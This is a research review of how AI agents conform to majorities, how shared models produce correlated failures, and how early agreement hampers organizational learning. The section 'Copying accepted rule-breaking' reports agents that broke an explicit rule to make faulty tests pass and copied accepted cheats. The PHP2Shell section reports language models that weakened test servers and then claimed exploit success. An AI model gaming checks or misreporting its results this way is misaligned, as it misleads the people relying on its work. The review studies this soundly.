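AI agents can follow a majority even when nothing is at stake. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents each held one of two arbitrary opinions, labeled with random letters. One at a time, agents saw everyone's current choice and chose again, without being told to agree. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always reached complete agreement, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

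De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated this with 100 pairs of real opinions, on which models do have leanings. For almost all of the nine models and the opinion pairs, one formula described an agent's choice well:

chance of choosing A = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, h is the model's own leaning toward A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

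Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group tends to drift toward A. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only about 6% of the time. The group then settles with about 48 agents supporting B, even though every agent leans toward A.

In the analysis, groups could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% for ChatGPT. On the other pairs, the agents' leaning toward one opinion was too strong. For example, Gemma agents always came back to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however the group started.

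De Marzo and colleagues also warn that a small number of stubborn agents can tip a group permanently, but their main example added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, which is not a small number. More importantly, the ordinary agents didn't switch back after the stubborn ones left. None of them remembered the takeover, but each still saw a majority for B, the option the stubborn agents had backed.

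Larger groups can also behave differently from smaller ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two agents from a population each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and never sees the whole population. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then had a program draw choices from those probabilities.

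Playing the game could strengthen a model's preference, create one or reverse it. GPT-4o started out neutral between "White" and "African", but its populations settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and every time with 1,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". In a small group, the word that happens to succeed early tends to win, but these chance effects average out in a large group, where a slight bias in how agents respond to their recent history can decide the result.

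This isn't groupthink, because the game rewards matching and neither word is better than the other. But it is a good reason not to assume that a thousand agents will behave like the one a developer tested.

### Losing the best answer in the group

Pappu and colleagues used tasks with better and worse answers, borrowed from research on human teams. In one, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The researchers gave one of four agents the reasoning behind NASA's own ranking. The teams' rankings contained 79% more error than that agent's ranking did when it worked alone. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't reduce the gap, which was then 82%. Earlier research had found that human teams match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is.

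In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater was of little use because the crew would be on the moon's sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid, but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams tended to fall further behind their expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55) and when the team was larger.

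In groupthink, members usually leave awkward facts out of the discussion. Here the expert stated the awkward fact and the others acknowledged it, but they still compromised between their positions. The compromise may have helped in one way, since an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, teams of more capable models answered 29% correctly, while at least one member was right on 46.5%. The paper describes this 38% relative shortfall as a failure to match the best member. But the best member changes from question to question, so meeting this standard would require knowing in advance who was right. When the researchers told teams which agent was strongest on each question, the score rose to 35%.

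The procedure may be partly responsible, because every agent announced its opinion before the discussion, and human groups also do much worse on hidden profiles when members state their preferences before exchanging facts. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), a follow-up that Pappu also led, suggests that better organization can help a great deal. Its teams learned from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and share information. On five mathematics and physics tests, they averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. They would have scored 59.0% by choosing a correct answer whenever at least one member had given one independently. The gains were largest on tests where a team could recognize correct reasoning once a member produced it.

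The case for debate is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, at least for small models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of the same model discuss hard problems for three rounds and then vote. They compared this with having each copy recheck its own work alone. As a further control, they gave agents written reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of extra text that contains no opinion about the question.

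In the worst cases, agents adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time and abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading other agents' reasoning. The vote could also discard a correct minority answer, and in the worst case it missed an answer that at least one agent had found on 32 of every 100 problems. Debate used two to three times as much computation as having agents recheck their own answers and was never more accurate. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the results fit with correlated errors, since copies of one model give one another little new information.

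### More agents, few new ideas

Discussion can also narrow the range of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics and measured the effective number of different ideas. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, scoring 8.50 out of 10 for overall quality compared with 7.88 for the junior researchers'.

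Groups with a designated leader produced very similar proposals, which Chen and colleagues blame on authority. But groups with no assigned roles did too, so adding a leader may not have reduced variety much. When the agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors, so seniority alone doesn't explain the similarity either. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to about 3.3.

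Much of this similarity was between separate discussions, as each topic had 50 with no contact between them. Within a discussion, ideas became slightly more varied over the rounds. So "echo chamber", one of the paper's terms for the result, is slightly misleading. Agents influenced one another within each group, but the groups reached similar proposals because they shared a model, a topic and a way of working. An organization that ran 50 such committees could mistake their agreement for 50 independent endorsements.

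### Copying accepted rule-breaking

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents normalize deviance. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct work that failed, or they could cheat by breaking an explicit rule to make their work pass.

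Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison alone could mislead, because some problems may simply invite more cheating. But Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which rules this out. The table shows how many agents then cheated:

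| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These are all OpenAI models, and about 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, including those that produced the 94% figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a different experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are safe.

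Cheating also spread when agents could not see whether a check had accepted their neighbors' work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, perhaps because they saw honest work failing. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

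As at NASA, acceptance became a precedent. One agent wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", much as an engineer might point to a signed waiver. Objections also worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the team's record marked it as accepted.

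The agents also differed from NASA's engineers in other ways. The engineers believed they were following the rules, while the agents that cheated had just read a rule against it. In the networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when nobody posted warnings. But Vaid counted only whether agents cheated, so the study can't show whether the cheats became more serious, as the tolerated damage to the O-rings did. The effect also faded quickly, whereas NASA's lowered standard lasted for years. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

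Catching a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. They may have learned from it how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, rather than taken it as permission.

### Pressure, evidence or trained agreeableness?

According to social psychologists, people conform mainly because they treat other people's answers as evidence or because they want to fit in. Models could also conform because of post-training, which rewards answers that human judges like and may teach a model to go along with whoever is speaking.

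Following a majority is often sensible. Suppose an agent has a clue that is right 70% of the time, and two colleagues with equally good, independent clues choose the other option. The chance that the colleagues are right is

(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

so the agent should switch. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses this kind of calculation as a benchmark for nine models. When clues were 67% or 70% reliable, the models gave too little weight to all the evidence, including their colleagues' answers. When clues were only 55% reliable, they gave their colleagues' answers more than one and a half times the proper weight and gave their own clue too little. The researchers compare this to social pressure, but the models may just have been bad at weighing weak evidence.

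The calculation also assumes that the colleagues are independent. If they are copies of the same model, their agreement should hardly change a sensible agent's mind.

A good way to detect something other than evidence is to change a detail that has no bearing on the answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. With no group labels, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time. The researchers then labeled the peers as members of the model's own group or another one, using colors, model families, or AI and human. In some versions, one more peer gave the right answer. These are the average rates of switching to the wrong answer:

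| | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the right answer | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Member of own group gives it | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Member of other group gives it | 21.4% | 8.3% |

Even meaningless color labels affected how often models conformed. A "blue" model followed a wrong "green" majority only 4.2% of the time. Sensible updating can't explain that, and ordinary human peer pressure doesn't explain the whole pattern either. In the classic experiments, a single ally made people far more willing to resist a wrong majority, but here an ally from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. These effects were smaller than in people, though, and most of them disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as many current agents do.

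Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested for social pressure more directly by asking six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that its colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five conformed more when told that the vote would count toward a performance review.

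No review existed, and a model has no job to lose. It may have been writing what a nervous employee would do in that scene. Imitated pressure can harm a decision as much as real pressure, but the difference matters for the remedy because rewriting a prompt is much easier than changing what people fear. Bito and colleagues found that public voting and better-informed colleagues changed the early internal activity of one of the models in different ways. The two kinds of conformity may therefore have different mechanisms, though the analysis is preliminary.

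Trained agreeableness remains the least tested explanation. Pappu and colleagues suspect it but didn't compare post-trained models with their base versions. A better test would give the same discussion to copies of one model saved after each stage of training. If conformity rose sharply after training on human preferences, agreeableness would be a likely cause. If the base model already sided with the majority, the habit would probably come from human text.

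Vaid kept the message describing the accepted cheat the same but changed who seemed to have written it. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so most of that copying didn't depend on having a teammate to follow.

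## Have shared systems caused correlated failures in real use?

Shared systems have produced correlated outcomes in real use, most clearly in hiring. One vendor's algorithms rejected some people for every job they applied for, more often than chance would predict. It is much harder to find a case in which many users of one foundation model made the same harmful mistake. Financial regulators have warned that this could happen, but the events they cite had other causes.

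### One vendor and 3.4 million applicants

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for other companies. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people submitted 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers in 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing.

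Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters couldn't read them all.

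The researchers found 42 models that each screened applicants at more than one company, so a rejection at one company guaranteed a rejection at any other using the same model. But very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, employers had different models that used the same game results. Pymetrics kept these results for 330 days and reused them whenever the person applied again, so one bad performance could affect a person's applications for most of a year.

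Some people will fail everywhere just by bad luck, so the researchers compared the records with a baseline in which every decision is independent. Take a person who applies to three positions. The baseline is the chance that three different people, one picked at random from the applicants to each position, would all fail. To calculate it, we multiply the positions' rejection rates together. For four positions that each reject 41.8% of applicants, the baseline is

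0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

or 3%. In the records, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. For ten positions with the same rejection rate, the baseline is only about 0.02%, but 4% of people who applied to ten failed at all ten. These baselines are rough, because they use the average rejection rate. The researchers used each position's own rate and still found more people failing everywhere than chance would predict, however many applications they had made.

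The 4% figure is based on the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents only about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, but more than half a million applied at least twice, so the general pattern is better supported.

### Were the rejections mistakes?

Employers who can recognize good applicants will reject the same people more often than this baseline predicts, even if they share nothing. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and each employer rejects them 20% of the time. The other half are weak, and each employer rejects them 60% of the time. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for four applications is 2.6%. But the share of applicants who will fail at all four is

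(0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.066

or 6.6%, although no two employers use the same vendor. The baseline ignores how strong applicants are, much as a simple null model of exam answers ignores how hard the questions are.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking at employers that didn't all depend on one vendor. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies and recorded which got callbacks. In their data, the share of invented applicants who got no callbacks was close to the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

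I would expect the baseline to fit those data anyway, because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing.

Hardly any of the applicants were strong or weak enough for employers to agree about them. All the jobs were entry-level. The economists rarely sent an identical résumé to two employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which résumés belonged to the same "person". A better comparison would follow real people as they applied to employers that used different vendors.

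In a simulation run at the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of past applicants with every applicable model. None of the 939 people with usable results failed all 495 models, and the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or about 11%. If that person had applied for ten jobs picked at random, they would still have had about a one in three chance of failing the screening for all ten.

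Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that had screened at least one of the same applicants as the models the person had actually faced. That left an average of 145 models per person, compared with 1.23 in reality. People had to make 25 applications before the share who failed everywhere fell below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only put an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would probably have taken even more applications.

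A vendor's overall figures, combined across many employers, can also hide unequal treatment. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which meets the four-fifths standard. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

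The study can't show how many rejections were mistakes, because the researchers didn't know how well the rejected people would have done the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan's reply also applies, since a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one whichever algorithm employers use. The records cover only applications that went through pymetrics, so someone who failed ten times there may have found work elsewhere. These models were classifiers trained on game results, not foundation models. The study is good evidence that sharing a vendor can link employers' decisions, but it provides little evidence of how strongly a shared chatbot would link them.

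### Products that fail on the same cases

An earlier paper, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of baseline to examine commercial services whose mistakes researchers could check. The services, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, recognized spoken commands, named the emotion on a face or judged whether a text was positive. Another team had tested three competing services on each of 11 datasets every year from 2020 to 2022.

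On all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent services with the same error rates would have. These are three examples:

| | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

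Competition did little to help the people whom every service failed. When a service improved, an average of 27% of its earlier mistakes were on cases that both competitors also got wrong, but only 10% of the mistakes it fixed were on such cases. On one dataset, Amazon's service became more accurate overall, but it corrected 78 of these cases and began to fail on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of cases that all three services failed stayed the same.

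Difficulty explains part of the overlap. All three services failed more often on faces that human labelers disagreed about, but they also failed on some that the labelers found easy. For difficulty to explain the whole pattern, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues considered extreme. They suspected that shared data or components also contributed, but they couldn't check because the companies disclosed little about their services.

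Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish the right answers. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. However, the models' shared failures depended on skin color. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin color. Two dermatologists and two models are too few to show how doctors and models differ in general, but the results do show that models with a low average overlap can still have a high overlap for a particular group.

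The companies were selling these services, but the failures occurred on test datasets. Nobody recorded whether customers tried the other two services after one failed them.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were in effect "a single oracle with noise".

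That figure overstates how much the models depend on one another, because all three errors are measured against the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, everyone's forecast is too low, even if the forecasts were made independently.

Suppose events happen 20% of the time, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Two forecasters know nothing about any of the questions. For each one, they separately flip a coin and answer either 0% or 40%. Their forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and nothing to do with each other. But the correlation between their errors is

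0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

which is higher than the models' correlation. So a correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show that models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research, which may have used different questions or measured errors differently. It would be better to calculate individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

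All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a separate sign that they share a fault. The coin-flippers don't have this bias, since their forecasts average 20%. The models may be biased toward predicting that events will happen, or their uncertain forecasts may just be too close to 50%.

The study also tested whether AI had influenced human forecasters. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it had also moved toward the truth, as people usually do when they get more information, and the two were often in the same direction. After adjusting for this, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated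 with a shift of 0.23 points toward the models, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36).

This doesn't show that AI had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the measured one, and the results are compatible with anything from a shift of 0.27 points away from the models to one of 0.73 points toward them. The timing also made an effect hard to find, because ChatGPT had been available for only about two months and the three models that supplied the forecasts didn't exist yet.

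Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Other users may be easier to influence, since people in experiments often accepted a model's wrong answer.

Even a close match between people's errors and a model's wouldn't prove that the model influenced them, because models learn from what people write. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd most overestimated the likelihood of events on largely the same topics as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87). This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models may have inherited a human bias. If so, a person who shares the bias and asks a model for a second opinion would get the same mistake from it.

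### Warnings and events in finance

Financial regulators worry about correlated failures because firms that each seem safe can still cause a crisis by acting alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways this could happen with AI. If many banks used the same open-source components, an unnoticed flaw could lead them all to misjudge the same risks and lend to the wrong borrowers. If traders relied on the same few models or datasets, they might buy the same assets and then all sell at once in a crisis, pushing prices down further. If banks' customer services depended on a few vendors' models, one outage could stop urgent payments at many firms.

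To support these warnings, the Bank of England cites two past events. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk. In July 2024, a flawed update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, caused computer failures worldwide and interrupted some banking and payment services. These events show that shared assumptions and shared suppliers can both cause widespread failures in finance. Neither was a failure of an AI model, however, and neither shows whether AI makes such failures more likely.

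Customers could tell right away when a payment service stopped working, but the mispriced loans looked sound until borrowers stopped paying. If a foundation model gave many banks the same slightly wrong estimate of risk, the error would also be hard to notice at first.

In April 2025, the Bank of England thought that AI models that trade on their own weren't yet widely used, and that the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage. Insurers already used AI models widely to set prices. About half of the financial firms that answered a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so they might have trouble telling whether their competitors depended on the same components. The Bank also said AI could make markets safer, for example by helping investment managers offer clients more individual portfolios, which might make their holdings less alike.

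Regulators have since begun to study these risks more closely. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank said it was running simulations, including tests of herding, in which traders all act the same way. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, called for better information on how market participants use AI. According to BIS's *Progress and peril*, supervisors need it to detect herding and correlated exposures that arise from models. BIS did not report that herding had happened, but supervisors may not yet be able to see such incidents, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety.

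Language models may herd less than some other kinds of AI. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran simulations comparing them with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws money because they expect others to. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior was varied and hard to predict. Simulated investors may not behave like real ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that language models will always act alike.

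### Thousands of exploits that didn't work

To blame an incident on monoculture, an investigator would need to show that many people relied on the same model, made the same mistake, and probably wouldn't have made it otherwise. No public investigation seems to have shown all of this for a foundation model. The AI-generated peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues studied come fairly close to meeting this standard, but nobody knows which models the reviewers used or which of their scores were wrong.

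Another possible case is a security scare in October 2026 over two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. People soon posted thousands of programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that were supposed to exploit the flaws. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, reported that they didn't work against a standard PHP server. Most worked only if the server already had another serious flaw, which let a visitor choose a file for the server to run. Taylor blames language models, which he says sometimes made the test server vulnerable and then presented the result as a success.

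There is strong evidence that the exploits failed. Dozens of experts said that no attack had succeeded and that most available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). However, one Google analyst warned that limited attacks might already have begun.

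There is much less evidence that thousands of people made the same mistake. It comes mainly from Taylor, who wrote about ten hours after the news broke. Counting the posted programs would also exaggerate the problem. VulnCheck, a company that tests exploits, describes fake AI-written exploits as common in *death by 20k pocs*, but it most often rejects GitHub projects because they contain no exploit code at all.

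The weakest part of the case is the claim that AI caused the shared mistake. Taylor doesn't show which model, if any, wrote each program. The programmers may have copied one another's code, which would make this a case of social influence. They may also have chosen the same shortcut because a server with a second flaw is much easier to attack. To test this, a researcher could give the original announcement to several models in fresh sessions and compare their exploits with ones people wrote without AI. If the models kept assuming a second flaw and people rarely did, Taylor's explanation would be much more convincing.

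Website owners were lucky that this mistake made attacks fail, but security teams still had to sort real threats from false ones. Japanese banks went offline even though officials there knew of no successful attack. It isn't clear whether the fake exploits had anything to do with that. A security team that only counted the programs on GitHub could have concluded that thousands of people had independently confirmed an easy attack. Running a few of the programs on an ordinary server would have been a much better test.

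## Does early agreement stop organizations and societies from learning?

Early agreement can slow later learning, because people who already agree have little to learn from one another. Simulations show this clearly, and studies of companies and small groups partly support it. Some researchers think AI could have the same effect on whole societies, but their models depend on strong assumptions, and the data cover only a few years.

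If ten importers follow the same wrong answer about a customs rule, a fine will probably lead them to correct the mistake. That will be much harder if nobody at any of the firms still reads the rules.

### How organizations get stuck

An organization can stay with a poor method because it has become good at using it. Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap in 1988. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains that results depend on both a method's potential and the organization's skill at using it.

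Suppose a firm's old method could earn at most 100 a year, and its staff are skilled enough to earn 90. A new method could earn 150, but the staff would start at 60 and improve by 15 a year. The new method would match the old one in its third year and make up its earlier shortfall by the end of its fifth. A manager who compares them after a one-year trial will see that the new method earned 60 instead of 90 and go back to the old one, which the staff will then get even more practice with.

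Dorothy Leonard-Barton described a related problem in 1992, after studying 20 development projects at five companies. The skills, systems and values that made a company successful could also hold back new products, and she called them "core rigidities" when they did. For example, a company that owes its success to its engineers may give little weight to what its sales staff hear from customers.

Organizations also copy one another. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described how an industry can settle on one way of working even if it isn't the best. A government or a powerful customer may require it, managers may have learned it in the same professional schools, or firms unsure what to do may imitate a respected competitor. An importer could adopt an AI compliance tool for any of these reasons without knowing whether it works better than the old method.

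Rigidity is almost the reverse of normalization of deviance, because the standards stay fixed when they should change.

Shared norms can still help a company. Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study, which *Strong culture, reliable performance* summarizes, covered large public companies in 18 markets. In stable markets, companies with strong cultures, meaning norms that members widely shared and strongly held, had steadier results than companies without them. In volatile markets, that advantage disappeared, though this doesn't show that strong cultures did worse than weak ones there. Steady results may also help a company build a strong culture, so culture may not fully explain the steadier results.

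A company may be able to have strong norms and still adapt, but whether this combination improves performance depends partly on how we measure it. Kotrba and colleagues (2012) found that companies that were both consistent and adaptable did especially well on sales growth and on market value relative to book value. Their return on assets, however, was lower than the separate effects of the two traits would suggest.

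Steadier results can hurt a firm that needs to come first. Suppose a firm must score 2.5 standard deviations above the average to beat about a hundred competitors. An average firm has a 0.6% chance of doing so. A firm that averages 0.3 standard deviations better but varies 30% less has a 0.08% chance. March warned in 1991 that computers could lower a firm's chances in this way if they made decisions more reliable without improving them much.

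### Why fast learners can leave everyone knowing less

March also built a simulation of how an organization and its members learn from each other. Reality consists of 30 questions, each with two possible answers. On each question, each of the fifty members is equally likely to start out right, wrong or with no opinion. The organization's set of official beliefs, called its "code", starts out blank.

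In each round, a person who disagrees with the code on a question switches to the code's answer with probability p₁. The code learns only from people who are right about more questions than it is. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, it switches to their answer with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

Here p₂ is the code's learning speed, and k is the number of better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

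In March's simulation, everyone eventually holds the same beliefs as the organization's code, right or wrong, and learning stops. Across 80 runs of each setting, those final beliefs were by far the most accurate when the code was updated quickly from the beliefs of people who were slow to adopt it.

This may seem odd, because the code is usually more accurate than the average person, so anyone who copies it quickly tends to improve. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about a question, and the only person better informed than the code has the right answer. The code has to pick up that answer before the person abandons it. If the person stays better informed until then, the chance that the code succeeds is

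p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

If p₂ is 0.5, this chance is 91% when people learn slowly (p₁ = 0.1) and only 53% when they learn quickly (p₁ = 0.9). The right answer cannot be recovered once nobody holds it.

The code also copies mistakes from the organization's best-informed members. When members learn quickly, the organization ends up knowing more if the code learns slowly, probably because a fast-learning code spreads rough early beliefs before anyone can correct them.

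A group with a mix of fast and slow learners does better than one in which everyone learns at the same average speed. The slow learners supply most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners get most of the benefit, so nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly.

Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment showed that people who write with AI face a similar conflict between their own ratings and the group's variety. In the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, writers who choose how far to adopt a shared style may adopt it more than is best for the group, because they ignore how much others benefit from their distinctiveness.

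New recruits can restore some of the lost variety. They know less on average than the people they replace, but their knowledge overlaps less with the code. When people learn quickly, a moderate amount of turnover makes the code more accurate.

Turnover matters even more when reality changes. In one version of the simulation, each answer had a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because people who all agreed had no way to notice the changes. When newcomers replaced about 10% of people in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

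We can work out how quickly fixed beliefs go out of date at this rate. If learning stops when the code is right about 90% of the questions, the share it gets right after t rounds will average

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.96ᵗ

After 50 rounds, the figure is about 55%. Turnover also helps less if an organization hires people who already agree with its code. An employer could have this problem if new graduates had learned the job from the same AI model that its staff use.

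The simulation makes recovery especially hard because nobody in it can observe reality directly. Real importers have goods seized and pay fines, which gives them a reason to question the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, stresses that an organized group can learn in situations where isolated individuals can't, so the simulation isn't an argument for working alone.

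### Groups that are only partly connected

Like slow learning, limited contact between people can preserve variety. In a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, groups worked on a computer task in which people could build on earlier discoveries. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful, and the variety of solutions fell sharply. Partly connected groups kept more variety, which let them develop complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

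Groups can also limit how often members see each other's work. In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people could see their partners' routes all the time, some only in certain rounds, and some never. Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as people with no contact, and their average routes were about as good as those of groups in constant contact.

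But less contact doesn't always help. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 and reported in 2012 that groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even on a problem that researchers had expected to favor slower networks. The benefit of partial connection probably depends on how readily people stop searching once they see a good answer, and on whether the task rewards combining different discoveries.

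### Knowledge collapse

A foundation model resembles March's code in that many people learn from it, and developers may train later versions on what those people write. But in March's simulation, the well-informed people could be identified, and developers can't always tell which writers are well informed. However, they can train models on tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing a program that runs, so a model doesn't have to learn everything from its users.

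Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) uses a simulation to study "knowledge collapse", a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Knowledge in the simulation forms a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can pay full price to sample the whole curve, or pay less for an AI answer that comes from nearer the middle. They choose whichever they expect to benefit them more. The 100 most recent samples then become public knowledge, and later generations use what has survived to judge what is worth looking for.

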